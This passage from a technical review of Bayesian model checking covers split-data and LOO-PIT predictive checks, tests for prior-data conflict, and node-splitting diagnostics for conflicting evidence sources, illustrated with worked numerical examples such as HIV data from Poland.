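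Splitting the data can reduce power, because both the posterior and the comparison rest on fewer observations. The result also varies with the split, and the analyst can't use a discrepancy that needs all the data at once. Computing is not much of an obstacle, because the additional fit takes about half as long as the original one when the data are split roughly in half, as Li and Huggins recommend.

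A more serious limitation is that the power of a single split may never reach 100%, however much data there are. If the model cannot match the long-run average of the discrepancy, Li and Huggins show that the power does approach 100%. But suppose that it can match the average and gets only the spread wrong. For the sample mean, let r be the true standard deviation of the data divided by the one the model implies. In large samples, a two-sided check at the 5% level then raises an alarm with probability

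2Φ(−1.96/r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For r = 1 this is the false-alarm rate of 5%. In one of their simulations, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model to counts whose variance was 201 times as large as the model implied. The formula gives 89%, and the simulated power did indeed stay around 90% as the sample grew. If the model overstates the spread, r is below 1 and the alarms all but disappear.

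Although the theorem assumes independent observations, the same arithmetic applies to the coin that comes up in runs. Suppose the analyst fits the model to the first half of a long series and checks the number of heads in the second half. The runs make this number vary about three times as much as the model implies, so the check raises an alarm in about 51% of these series. If the analyst had instead assigned tosses to the two halves at random, both halves would contain pieces of the same runs, and the alarm rate would be only 5%. Li and Huggins therefore advise choosing a split that suits the structure of the data and the purpose of the model. For time series, the analyst can hold out the final stretch or short stretches throughout.

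Li and Huggins propose the divided split check to get past the limit on power. It divides the data into k groups, runs a single split check within each, and tests whether the k p-values look uniform. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the p-values and that of a uniform distribution. Too many p-values will be near 0 and 1 if the model understates the spread of the data, or near 1/2 if it overstates it. Either pattern becomes obvious with enough groups.

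The number of groups, k, has to stay below √N for N observations. Even for a correct model, the p-values are only approximately uniform, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the group size. A test on k p-values can detect departures of about 1/√k, so each group needs more observations than there are groups. Li and Huggins suggest N^0.49 groups for well-behaved models. With 5,000 observations, that makes 64 groups of about 78, each of which must still be split in two. In their simulations with wrong variances, the power of the divided check reached 100% in every case except the mildest, where the variance was only 10% too small. The ordinary check of the mean had no power in any of these cases. But when they put only a tenth of each group on one side of the split, the divided check's false-alarm rate was still too high at 5,000 observations.

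### Leaving out one observation at a time

When data are scarce, an analyst may prefer to predict each observation from a model fitted to all the others. The leave-one-out probability integral transform is the predictive probability of a value no larger than the one observed. If the model is right, these probabilities should be nearly uniform across the data set. Software can usually compute them without refitting the model for each observation, by reweighting draws from the full posterior.

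Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show why the usual tests of uniformity fail for LOO-PIT values. Each observation is left out of its own prediction but used in all the others, so the values are not independent. The correlation between any two of them is only of order 1/n, but the effect adds up if the model has many effective parameters relative to the number of observations. The values are then spread more evenly than independent ones would be, so a test that assumes independence rejects too rarely. In simulations of a correct model with 50 groups of 5 to 15 observations, a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejected the model at most 0.2% of the time.

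Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that allow for the dependence. The simplest, called PIET-C, turns each value u_i into a p-value of its own, p_i = 2 min(u_i, 1 − u_i), and combines them as

T = (1/n) Σ tan( (0.5 − p_i)π )

Each term has a Cauchy distribution if p_i is uniform. A p_i of 0.001 contributes about 318 to the sum, so the most extreme terms dominate T. Correlation between the terms therefore has little effect on the probability of a very large T, and the analyst can compare T with a Cauchy distribution without knowing the correlations.

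In the same simulations, with 5,000 data sets per setting, the false-alarm rate of PIET-C was between 4.7% and 5.2%. The other two tests, which use the sorted values and their ranks, were conservative for flexible models, with rates as low as 0.4% and 0.1%. Tesso and Vehtari then measured power with a normal model for 50 groups of 5. PIET-C did much better than the alternatives when the data had heavy tails, and all three tests had some advantage when the data were skewed. When the data had lighter tails than the model, the power of all three tests dropped to zero. PIET-C lost power because it responds to individual values that are too close to 0 or 1, and light-tailed data have too few of those. The tests also ignore the order of the observations, so they would not detect the runs in the coin example.

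A method that takes less computation is to draw a single θ from the posterior and run an ordinary test as if θ were the true value. The p-value is calibrated in large samples, but two analysts with the same data and model can get different answers. In Tesso and Vehtari's simulations, the method had a false-alarm rate between 4.4% and 6.0%. It was generally less powerful than their tests, except where noise in the data mattered more than uncertainty about the parameters. Combining results from many draws makes the answer more stable, but in the simulations it raised the false-alarm rate to between 6% and 11%.

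### A discrepancy that needs no repair

Since P is the average of Q over the posterior, averaging does no harm if Q is nearly the same for every plausible θ. This happens when the distribution of the discrepancy hardly depends on θ. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value under the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, proves that one widely used discrepancy has this property in large samples. It is

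T = √n × max over y of | F_n(y) − F(y | θ̂) |

where F_n(y) is the share of observations no larger than y, and F(y | θ̂) is the probability of such a value under the model with θ set to an estimate θ̂. The analyst estimates θ again for each replicated data set. A change in θ moves the data and the estimate together, so most of its effect cancels.

The theorem covers independent observations of a single continuous quantity. It requires the model to be smooth in its parameters, the posterior to become approximately normal around the true value, and θ̂ to be the maximum likelihood estimate or an estimate equivalent to it in large samples. Shen tested the result with a gamma model, a common model for positive quantities such as waiting times. With a reasonable prior, the p-values were close to uniform with as few as ten observations. With a badly placed prior and the posterior mean as the estimate,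 the p-values were too small in small samples, which means extra false alarms. Using the maximum likelihood estimate avoided this problem and takes much less computing, because the posterior mean requires a new Bayesian fit for every replicated data set.

With 100 observations, the check was effective at detecting data from two other families of distributions and data whose mean depended on a variable the model left out. A discrepancy designed for the omitted variable had more power in that case but was insensitive to the other two faults. Like the leave-one-out tests, the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov discrepancy does not depend on the order of the observations, so it can't replace a discrepancy designed to detect dependence. Shen advises that analysts who choose a discrepancy of this kind can keep the ordinary posterior predictive check and don't need the more elaborate procedures.

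### Is a conservative check good enough?

Analysts who improve a model in rounds, fixing the most obvious fault each time, may not mind a conservative check. Tesso and Vehtari say the conservatism of their two tests does no harm if it is mild, because one often wants to avoid rejecting a model without good reason. Li and Huggins suggest that the single split check's low sensitivity to small deviations may be useful, since such deviations are almost inevitable in real data. The divided check, by contrast, will reject a model for a fault too small to matter if there is enough data. The posterior predictive p-value also keeps its literal meaning, which Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson describe as the probability of the discrepancy being "as large tomorrow as it is today".

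This defence works well when a check indicates a problem. By Meng's bound, a correct model with a correct prior gives a p-value of 0.001 or lower at most 0.2% of the time, so an analyst who gets such a value has almost certainly found something worth fixing. The defence works less well when the check indicates no problem, which is when people stop improving a model. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson warn that a high rate of missed faults can be particularly dangerous in model checking.

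The conservatism can be severe. For the normal mean with ten measurements, σ = 1 and σ₀ = 1, a correct model gives p-values that mostly lie between 0.25 and 0.52 and fall below 0.05 less than once in 10¹⁸ data sets. An analyst can test whether a check is this weak by simulating data that contain the suspected fault and running the check on them. If those p-values also stay near 0.5, a value near 0.5 for the real data is no evidence that the fault is absent.

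## How can a clash between prior and data be detected?

Suppose the ten measurements average 3 in this last model, where the measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior probability that θ lies at least that far from 0 is about one in 370. This is a prior-data conflict, in which the prior puts little probability on the parameter values that the data support. The posterior predictive check doesn't detect it. With the squared distance between the sample mean and θ as the discrepancy, the formula of Hjort and colleagues gives a p-value of 0.40. The posterior has moved to a mean of 2.73 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so replicated data sets also average near 3.

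### Comparing the data with what the prior predicts

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, proposed a test that checks only for conflict between the prior and the data. It uses a sufficient statistic, a summary T that contains all the data's information about θ. Once T is known, the distribution of the rest of the data does not depend on θ. A minimal sufficient statistic can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains no unnecessary detail. For coin tosses assumed to be independent, it is the number of heads, and for normal measurements with a known variance, it is the sample mean.

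The test is Box's overall check applied to T alone instead of the whole data set. If m(t) is the prior predictive density of T, the p-value is

p = Pr{ m(T) ≤ m(t_obs) }, with T drawn from its prior predictive distribution

In the example, the sample mean equals θ plus an error with variance 1/10, so its prior predictive distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.1. The observed mean of 3 is 3/√1.1 = 2.86 standard deviations from 0, which gives a p-value of 0.0042. Recalibrating the posterior predictive p-value of 0.40 by the method of Hjort and colleagues also gives 0.0042.

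The extra 0.1 in the variance allows for the error in the data. With a single measurement of 3 instead of ten measurements, the p-value would be 0.034, because one measurement could easily be that high even if θ were only 2.

Evans and Moshonov also try the test on yes-or-no data, with a prior that puts most of its weight on success rates below one half. Ten observations from a process with a 90% success rate included nine successes, and the p-value was 0.0001. Ten from a process with a 25% rate included one success, and the p-value was 0.74.

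With the uniform prior of the coin example, every number of heads is equally probable, so the p-value is always 1 and no conflict is possible. Evans and Moshonov think any prior described as noninformative must have this property. But the p-value also depends on how the experiment is designed. Suppose the first head comes after 99 tails. The p-value is 1 if the analyst planned exactly 100 tosses, but 0.01 if the plan was to toss until the first head, even though the posterior is the same. Evans and Moshonov explain that tossing until the first head makes no sense for a coin that never lands heads, yet the uniform prior puts weight on every interval near θ = 0. This may not satisfy readers who think that only the likelihood should matter, since the check depends on data that could have occurred but did not.

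### Why the likelihood comes first

Evans and Moshonov refine Box's factorisation by splitting the prior predictive distribution in two:

p(y, θ) = p(y | t) × m(t) × p(θ | t)

The first factor is the distribution of the data given T. It involves neither θ nor the prior, so the analyst can use it to check the likelihood. The analyst can use the second factor to check the prior. The third factor is the posterior.

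The coin that comes up in runs shows how well this can work. If the tosses are independent, all 184,756 arrangements of ten heads and ten tails are equally likely, whatever θ is. Only two of them have 18 repeats, so the probability of that many repeats is about one in 92,000, and calculating it requires no prior.

A test of the prior is meaningful only if the likelihood has passed its own check. Suppose the ten measurements with a mean of 3 really had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Their average would then have a standard error of about 3.2, so a true mean of 0 would be quite plausible. An analyst who skipped the likelihood check would wrongly discard a good prior. That check would have revealed the mistake, because the squared deviations from the sample mean would add up to about 900 instead of about 9. If no value of θ describes the data, it is also unclear which values the prior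 should have favoured.

Bayarri and Castellanos, in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, avoid informative priors when they check models. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, quotes them as saying that checks with such priors cannot separate a bad prior from a bad model, and he answers that the factorisation does separate them. He is right about faults that can be detected through p(y | t), but a constant shift in all the measurements cannot be detected that way. If Newcomb had used a prior centred on the correct value of 33.0 with a standard deviation of 1, then even without the two outliers his data would have given a conflict p-value of roughly one in 100,000, because of a fault in the apparatus rather than the prior.

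### Removing variation that has nothing to do with the prior

A minimal sufficient statistic can still contain irrelevant variation, because some function of it may be ancillary, meaning that its distribution is the same for every θ. Evans and Moshonov use an example from Cox and Hinkley in which a laboratory picks one of two instruments at random and takes one reading. The minimal sufficient statistic consists of the reading and which instrument was used, and the latter is ancillary.

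Suppose the prior is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reading is 6. The p-value is about two in a billion if the instrument has an error of 0.1, and 0.55 if its error is 10. The analyst should use the distribution for the instrument that produced the reading, not an average over both instruments. If the model gave that instrument a small chance of being selected, its selection may be surprising, but the surprise is evidence against the likelihood, not the prior.

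Conditioning matters most when the sufficient statistic does not compress the data. For measurements from a Cauchy distribution with an unknown centre, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sorted list. The gaps between the sorted values are ancillary, so Evans and Moshonov hold them fixed and check only the location of the whole list. They drew ten values from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, and the sample ranged from −4.5 to 18.7. Despite the extreme value, a normal prior with variance 1 conflicts with these data only if its centre is more than about 3 away from 0.

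Some models have several ancillary statistics that cannot be combined into one. In an example from Evans and Moshonov, a count of 1 out of 10 indicates a conflict after conditioning on one ancillary statistic but not after conditioning on the other. They accept a conflict found by either check, which is reasonable because the checks concern different aspects of the data, but each additional check raises the false-alarm rate.

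### A p-value that does not depend on the scale

The test ranks the values of T by probability density, which depends on the scale of measurement, so the p-value can change when T is transformed. For example, the exponential of the sample mean is also a minimal sufficient statistic. Using the mean, averages of 3 and −3 both give a p-value of 0.0042. Using its exponential, an average of 3 gives 0.0021 and an average of −3 gives 0.22. The exponential squeezes all negative averages into the interval between 0 and 1, which raises their density.

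Evans and Jang (2011), in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*, use a version of the test that they had developed a year earlier to remove this problem. They replace m(t) with

m*(t) = m(t) × E( s(y) | T(y) = t )

where s(y) is the factor by which T stretches volumes near the data set y. In the example, the stretching cancels the squeezing exactly, and both averages give 0.0042 again. Evans and Jang say that the two versions agree for discrete data and otherwise seem to give very similar values. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) calls the corrected version difficult to apply.

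### Measuring how far the posterior has moved

A statistic computed from the posterior avoids the issue, because the posterior is the same whichever sufficient statistic the analyst uses. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure how far the data have moved the posterior away from the prior. Their measure is the Rényi divergence,

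R_α(y) = (1/(α − 1)) × log ∫ ( p(θ | y) / p(θ) )^(α−1) p(θ | y) dθ

for some α > 0. As α approaches 1 it becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior to the prior, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of posterior to prior density. The p-value is the probability that a data set from the prior predictive distribution would give at least as large a divergence.

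For ten measurements with an average of 3, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 4.46, compared with an average of 1.20 under the prior predictive distribution. In this model, the divergence increases with the distance between the sample mean and the prior mean for every α, so the p-value is again 0.0042.

In other models the two tests can disagree. Suppose an analyst puts a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads and sees 100 heads in 100 tosses. The test of Evans and Moshonov gives a p-value of 1, but the divergence check with unlimited α gives 2/101, or about 0.02, because the posterior is much more concentrated when the proportion of heads is near 0 or 1 than when it is in the middle. Nott and colleagues admit that a conflict with a uniform prior seems strange. Whether this result counts as a conflict depends on whether the term means that the data are improbable or that the analyst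 has learned unusually much from them.

Like recalibration, the divergence check needs a new posterior for every simulated data set, so Nott and colleagues use fast approximations. They tried these on deaths from stomach cancer in 20 cities in Missouri, with three priors of equal width centred on about 8, 6 and 4.5 deaths per 10,000 men. The first prior agreed with the data and the third clearly did not. The p-values for the three priors, in the same order, were 0.58, 0.25 and 0.03.

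### Expanding the prior

These checks do not let the analyst ask about one particular feature of the prior, such as the weight of its tails. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, embed the prior in a larger family p(θ | γ), in which the original prior has γ = γ₀. They then ask how quickly the probability of the data changes as γ moves away from γ₀:

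S(y) = d/dγ log p(y | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

S(y) also equals the posterior average of the derivative of log p(θ | γ), so the analyst can compute it from posterior draws. A large value means a small change in the prior would make the data much more probable. The p-value again comes from comparing S(y) with its values for data sets drawn from the prior predictive distribution.

If γ is the prior variance in the normal example, S(y) is 3.26, whereas it would average 0 if the prior were right. S(y) grows with the squared distance between the sample mean and the prior mean, so the p-value is again 0.0042. For the coin, mixing the prior with a uniform prior leads in large samples to the test of Evans and Moshonov, and mixing it with the Jeffreys prior, another standard default, leads to the divergence check. Choosing between the two tests therefore amounts to choosing which alternative prior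 to compare the original with.

The method is more useful when the shape of the prior is in doubt. The LASSO is a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Its estimates are the most probable coefficients under a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Nott and colleagues expand this prior into a family whose density falls off as exp(−c|β|^q), where q = 1 gives the Laplace prior and q = 2 the normal. In simulated regressions with 25 to 200 observations and 25 to 100 coefficients, an approximate version of their check compared well with an existing test based on the kurtosis of the estimated coefficients. It was sometimes more powerful when there were fewer coefficients than observations. In an application to quantum measurements, they compared two expansions, and each worked best on the kind of conflict it was designed to detect. The analyst therefore has to guess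 what might be wrong with the prior, as when choosing a discrepancy to check the likelihood.

### Checking one part of a prior at a time

A prior often has several parts, and a single p-value doesn't show which part conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov drew 20 measurements from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and combined them with a prior that put the mean near 50. They first checked the prior for the variance, using the sample variance, whose distribution doesn't depend on the mean, and got a p-value of 0.48. They then checked the prior for the mean, holding the sample variance fixed, and the p-value was zero to seven decimal places. Checking the sample mean without holding the sample variance fixed gave weaker evidence of conflict, a p-value of 0.0021, because that check allowed for large variances that the data had ruled out.

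In a hierarchical model, the lower-level parameters have a distribution of their own, whose parameters belong to a higher level. Evans considers several groups of measurements whose true means come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance τ². If the group averages are equally precise, their sum and sum of squares contain all the information about μ and τ². Once these two quantities are fixed, the standardised group averages have a known distribution that does not depend on the prior for μ and τ², even if that prior is improper. The analyst can then test, for example, whether one group is too far from the others for a normal distribution. This applies the residual check of Bailey and Box one level higher in the model.

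Most hierarchical models don't separate so neatly. Nott, Wang and colleagues instead average over the posterior of the higher-level parameters. They apply this method to deaths after complex heart surgery on children at twelve English hospitals. The model gives each hospital its own deviation from a common death rate, and they test whether the deviation of the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the subject of a public inquiry, conflicts with the distribution for the twelve. The one-sided p-value for Bristol was 0.010. It fell to 0.002 when they estimated the common rate and the spread without Bristol, presumably because Bristol's deaths had inflated the estimated spread. No other hospital had a p-value below 0.12 by either method.

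### When only a simulator is available

Many scientific models are programs that simulate data and have no formula for the likelihood, so the analyst often can't identify a minimal sufficient statistic. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* notes that a conflict check still works if it needs only simulated data, and suggests basing the check on a function of the posterior. To run the divergence check, the analyst draws θ from the prior, simulates a data set, approximates its posterior from other simulations and records the divergence. After many repetitions, the analyst sees where the divergence for the real data falls among the simulated ones.

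Checking the likelihood first is difficult because, without a sufficient statistic, there is no remaining part of the data whose distribution is unaffected by the prior. Evans concedes that this part can be hard to find in complicated models and would accept methods that separate the likelihood check from the prior only in large samples. In the galaxy-clustering analysis, where the real data seemed to lie outside the range of the simulations, a small p-value could have meant either that the prior covered too narrow a range of parameters or that the simulator was wrong.

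### What more data change

As data accumulate, the p-value of Evans and Moshonov does not go to zero in a conflict. Under general conditions it approaches

Pr{ p(θ) ≤ p(θ*) }, with θ drawn from the prior

where θ* is the true value. This is the prior probability of parameter values that the prior considers no more plausible than the true one. Evans and Jang proved the result in *A limit result for the prior predictive*. The divergence check has a similar limit, except that it measures the density of the prior relative to the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight where data distinguish better between neighbouring values of θ.

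If θ* is 3 in the normal example, the p-value converges to 0.0027 as the sample grows. More data locate θ* more precisely, but they can't show whether the prior was badly chosen or the prior was sensible and the case is unusual. If θ* is 1.5, the p-value converges to 0.13, so a test at the 5% level will eventually stop flagging a conflict.

The prior's influence, however, does fade with more data, as in the example of the students and the word "data". The prior lowers the estimate by almost a full posterior standard deviation when ten measurements average 3, but by only a tenth of a posterior standard deviation when a thousand do. The conflict is as strong as before but hardly affects the conclusion.

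Evans and Moshonov advise comparing the results with those from a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. In their example with nine successes in ten trials, the most probable success rate is 39% under the original prior and 90% under a uniform one, so the conflict clearly matters. With about 2,280 observations, the two estimates would differ by less than one percentage point, whatever the data.

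This only works for parameters that the additional data inform. Recording more operations at each of the twelve hospitals, for example, would add little information about how much hospitals vary in general. Nott, Seah and colleagues add that even a harmless conflict is worth knowing about, because it suggests that something went wrong when people turned their knowledge into a prior.

### What to do about a conflict

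The best response to a conflict depends on its cause. Nott, Seah and colleagues imagine a prior based on an earlier experiment whose data turn out to have been misreported. Correcting the data and the prior is unproblematic, even though the new data prompted the investigation. If nobody can find such a mistake, Evans and Moshonov think the scientifically justifiable response is to collect more data. They also accept that someone whose prior expresses a real belief may keep it, though readers should know about the conflict.

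A very wide prior almost never conflicts with the data, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) and *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) both warn that using one to avoid conflict biases the analysis. Suppose ten measurements average 0.8 and the question is whether θ is 0. One measure of the evidence is the posterior density at 0 divided by the prior density there. With a prior standard deviation of 1, this ratio is 0.18, which is evidence against θ = 0. With the same data and a prior standard deviation of 100, it is 12.9, which is evidence in favour of θ = 0.

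Evans and Jang look for a compromise. They call a second prior weakly informative relative to the original one if it would produce no more conflicts than the original when the data really come from the original's predictions. They can also say how much weaker it is. For the normal mean with unit data variance, a prior with variance

σ₂² = (1/n + σ₁²) × c(γ(1 − r)) / c(γ) − 1/n

produces a fraction r fewer conflicts at level γ, where σ₁² is the original variance and c(a) is the value that the square of a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a. An analyst can use this to draw up a sequence of ever weaker priors before seeing the data, and move along it only until the conflict disappears. For the ten measurements with an average of 3 and γ = 0.05, the steps might look like this:

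| Fewer conflicts than the original prior | Prior standard deviation | Conflict p-value | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original) | 1.00 | 0.004 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 0.012 | 2.79 |
| 75% | 1.30 | 0.025 | 2.83 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 0.046 | 2.87 |
| 95% | 1.59 | 0.064 | 2.89 |

The analyst would stop at the last row. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends a similar replacement for the probabilities of several categories, unless the analyst is convinced that the data will overwhelm the prior.

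A wider prior is not always weaker. Evans and Jang show this with an experiment in which 20 animals were given a toxin at four doses. In the usual model, the logarithm of the odds of death depends linearly on the dose. If the prior for the intercept becomes extremely wide, nearly all of its weight goes to death rates close to 0 or 100%. It then predicts that either all the animals will die or none will, so any other outcome conflicts with the prior.

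One objection is that such a replacement tunes the prior to the data, although the prior is supposed to express what people knew beforehand. Evans and Jang concede that this is "not ideal". They defend it on the grounds that the new prior keeps some of the original information, and they insist that the analyst report the original conflict and how it was resolved. Nott, Seah and colleagues add that the dependence on the data is very weak if the whole sequence of priors was fixed in advance. In the table, the choice moves the estimate by only about half a standard deviation. But an analyst who invents the replacement after seeing the average of 3 can't claim that it was fixed in advance. In either case, the final posterior doesn't include the uncertainty about which prior to use. Whether a Bayesian may revise a prior at all is a separate dispute.

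The analyst can avoid this objection by including the doubt in the prior from the start. Suppose the prior is a mixture that gives 95% of the weight to the original prior and 5% to one with a standard deviation of 5. If the ten measurements average 0.5, Bayes' rule lowers the weight of the wide prior to about 1%. If they average 3, its weight rises to 36% and the posterior mean is 2.82, without any need to replace the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) notes that in a conflict the original prior gives the observed statistic an unusually low predictive density, which is why a small amount of doubt can have a large effect. However, the analyst must think of the alternative beforehand, and the mixture is itself a prior that could conflict with the data.

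## How can conflict between sources of evidence be located?

Sources of evidence within a model can conflict with each other, just as a prior can conflict with data. In public health, for example, nobody can directly count people with undiagnosed infections, so statisticians estimate their number from surveys, clinical trials, official records and expert opinion, an approach called evidence synthesis. Each data source has its own likelihood, and expert opinion enters through the priors. Shared parameters connect the sources, so one source can affect estimates throughout the model.

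Suppose two surveys estimate the percentage of adults who have some disease. One gives 10 and the other 16, each with a standard error of 1. With normal errors and a flat prior, the posterior weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error:

mean = (10/1² + 16/1²) / (1/1² + 1/1²) = 13

standard deviation = 1/√(1/1² + 1/1²) = 0.71

The combined posterior's 95% interval runs from 11.6 to 14.4. The first survey alone gives 8.0 to 12.0, and the second gives 14.0 to 18.0. As with the two laboratories' coin tosses, neither supports the combined estimate, 13. The posterior would be the same if both surveys had given 13, because its mean would still be 13 and its standard deviation depends only on the surveys' standard errors.

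Conflict between two surveys is easy to see by comparing their estimates, but harder to detect when a dozen sources each inform a different combination of parameters.

### Drawing the model as a graph

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, look for such conflicts in a drawing of the model. In a directed acyclic graph, every parameter and every piece of data is a node. An arrow runs from one node (the parent) to another (the child) if the child depends directly on the parent, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Once the values of its parents are known, a node is independent of all other nodes except its own descendants. The joint probability is therefore a product with one factor per node:

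p(all nodes) = product of p(node | its parents)

Nodes without parents get a prior.

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, analyse a model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland. Three nodes have no parents: the share ρ of the male population who have sex with men, the share π of these men who have HIV, and the share κ of the infected who have a diagnosis. All three have uniform priors. The model fixes the population at N = 15,749,944, so the number of diagnosed men is D = Nρπκ. There are five pieces of data:

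| Data | What they inform |
|---|---|
| 35 of 1,536 (2.3%) | Share of men who have sex with men, ρ |
| 113 of 2,840 (4.0%) | Share of these men with diagnosed HIV, πκ |
| 136 of 2,725 (5.0%) | Share of these men with undiagnosed HIV, π(1 − κ) |
| 836 | Lower bound for D |
| 5,034 | Upper bound for D |

The first two rows imply about 14,300 diagnosed men, nearly three times the upper bound. The full model nevertheless gives a precise estimate of ρ, 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, although the sample gave 2.3% with a standard error of 0.4 points. The fitted model predicts about 15 men who have sex with men among the 1,536 men in that sample, but there were 35.

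### Splitting a node

Node-splitting cuts the graph at one quantity and compares what the evidence on each side implies about it. The steps are:

1. Choose a quantity θ.
2. Divide the evidence about θ into two groups with no data in common, and give each group its own copy of the quantity, θ_a and θ_b.
3. Fit the two parts separately. A copy that has lost its prior gets a reference prior, usually the Jeffreys prior, chosen to have little influence.
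4. Draw from both posteriors and compute the difference δ = h(θ_a) − h(θ_b), where h converts θ to a scale on which a flat prior is reasonable, such as the logarithm for a count.
5. Compute the conflict p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two tail probabilities:

c = 2 × min{ Pr(δ > 0 | y), Pr(δ ≤ 0 | y) }

For the two surveys, δ has a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of √2, so zero is 4.2 standard deviations away and the p-value is about 0.00002. If the second survey had a standard error of 3, the p-value would be 0.058, because a survey that imprecise could give 16 by chance.

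The conflict p-value is calibrated if the two posteriors are normal and the reference priors have negligible influence. It isn't conservative like posterior predictive p-values, because neither posterior uses the other's data. If the distribution of δ is skewed or has several peaks, the tail probabilities can be misleading. For these cases, Presanis and colleagues suggest using the probability that δ falls where its density is lower than at zero. The analyst has to estimate that density from the draws, and the result depends on how much the estimate is smoothed.

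An analyst can also split several quantities at once. In the 2013 paper, Presanis and colleagues fitted a straight growth line to the weights of each of 30 rats and compared each rat's intercept and slope with those predicted from the other 29. Rat 9 stood out, with a p-value of 0.003 or 0.006 depending on whether they assumed the differences were normally distributed.

In 2003 O'Hagan proposed drawing the two curves for θ, scaling each to a maximum height of 1, and finding the height z at which they cross between their peaks. His measure of conflict is −2 log z. The curves for the two surveys cross at θ = 13, where z is 0.011, so the measure is 9. Bayarri and Castellanos later found that the measure can be sensitive to the prior and that it is conservative because it uses the data twice.

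Marshall and Spiegelhalter (2007), in *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models*, replaced the crossing height with a p-value and kept the two sets of evidence apart. They designed the test for one unit in a hierarchical model, such as one of the twelve hospitals in the children's heart surgery example. One copy of Bristol's death rate would come from Bristol's own data, and the other from a prediction based on the other eleven hospitals. The p-value exactly or closely matches that of a predictive check on held-out data. Some parameters, such as a variance common to all units, are hard to estimate from one unit. Marshall and Spiegelhalter leave these unsplit and prevent the unit's data from influencing them. The 2013 paper extended the test to any node in a graph, so it could also compare one data source with another.

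### Where the Polish data disagree

Presanis and colleagues first separated the prior in the Polish model from each source of data. A joint test of all six resulting differences gave a p-value of 0.001. When each difference was tested separately, the smallest p-values were 0.008 for the upper bound on the number of diagnosed men and 0.039 for the number itself. The prior was part of the problem. The seemingly harmless uniform priors for ρ, π and κ each have a mean of one half, so together they imply an average of N/8, or about two million, diagnosed men.

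These splits could not compare the data sources with each other, since each source on its own informs only one quantity. Presanis and colleagues therefore left out one or two sources at a time and compared them with everything else. These are the results for each source on its own and for the two bounds together:

| Left out | Quantity compared | p-value | Adjusted for 28 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
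| Sample for ρ | ρ | < 0.0001 | 0.031 |
| Sample for diagnosed HIV | πκ | < 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Sample for undiagnosed HIV | π(1 − κ) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Lower bound | Lower bound for D | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Upper bound | Upper bound for D | < 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Both bounds | D | < 0.0001 | 0.026 |

The first two samples conflict with the bounds on D, as the multiplication above suggested. The value of 0.62 for undiagnosed HIV isn't evidence that this sample agrees with the others. The other sources provide information about undiagnosed infections only through the prior, so the sample had almost nothing to conflict with.

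### Testing many nodes

The last column is there because an analyst who tests enough nodes will find a conflict by chance. With 28 independent tests at the 5% level, a correct model has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm. The tests in the example are not independent, since they reuse the same data in different combinations. Presanis and colleagues divide the posterior mean of each difference by its posterior standard deviation to get a score z_k. The adjusted p-value is

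p_k = Pr{ max(|Z₁|, …, |Z_m|) ≥ |z_k| }

where Z₁ to Z_m are standard normal variables with the same correlations as the m differences. Allowing for the correlations makes the correction less severe than treating the tests as independent. Before the correction, 11 of the 28 p-values were below 0.05, and after it 5 were.

The correction assumes that the posterior is approximately normal, which is doubtful here. It raises the p-value for the upper bound from below 0.0001 to 0.99. The number of tests can't explain this rise, because even a Bonferroni correction, which would multiply the p-value by 28, would leave it below 0.003. The p-value probably rises so much because, without the count of 5,034, the posterior for the upper bound is extremely wide and far from normal, so its mean and standard deviation describe it badly. Presanis and colleagues advise treating adjusted values as exploratory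 in such cases.

Testing every node is also slow, because each split requires refitting the model. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) speeds this up for models with groups by replacing long simulations with a numerical approximation of the posterior. Another option is to split only at nodes near data that the full model fits badly, such as the 35 men where it predicted 15.

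That shortcut can miss a conflict, though. In the 2013 paper's model of pandemic influenza in England, the problem showed up in the posterior for the share of infections that cause symptoms, which had moved to an implausibly low range despite an informative prior. The model's fit to the data did not reveal it. Presanis and colleagues split the model at the number of people with symptoms, with blood tests for past infection on one side and estimates from doctors' visits, together with data on severe cases, on the other. They used a one-sided test because they already suspected that the estimates from doctors' visits were too low. The p-values for children were below 0.1, which they took as evidence of conflict. They found no conflict for adults, but only because so few adults had had blood tests that almost any number of adults with symptoms was plausible.

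### Where to make the split

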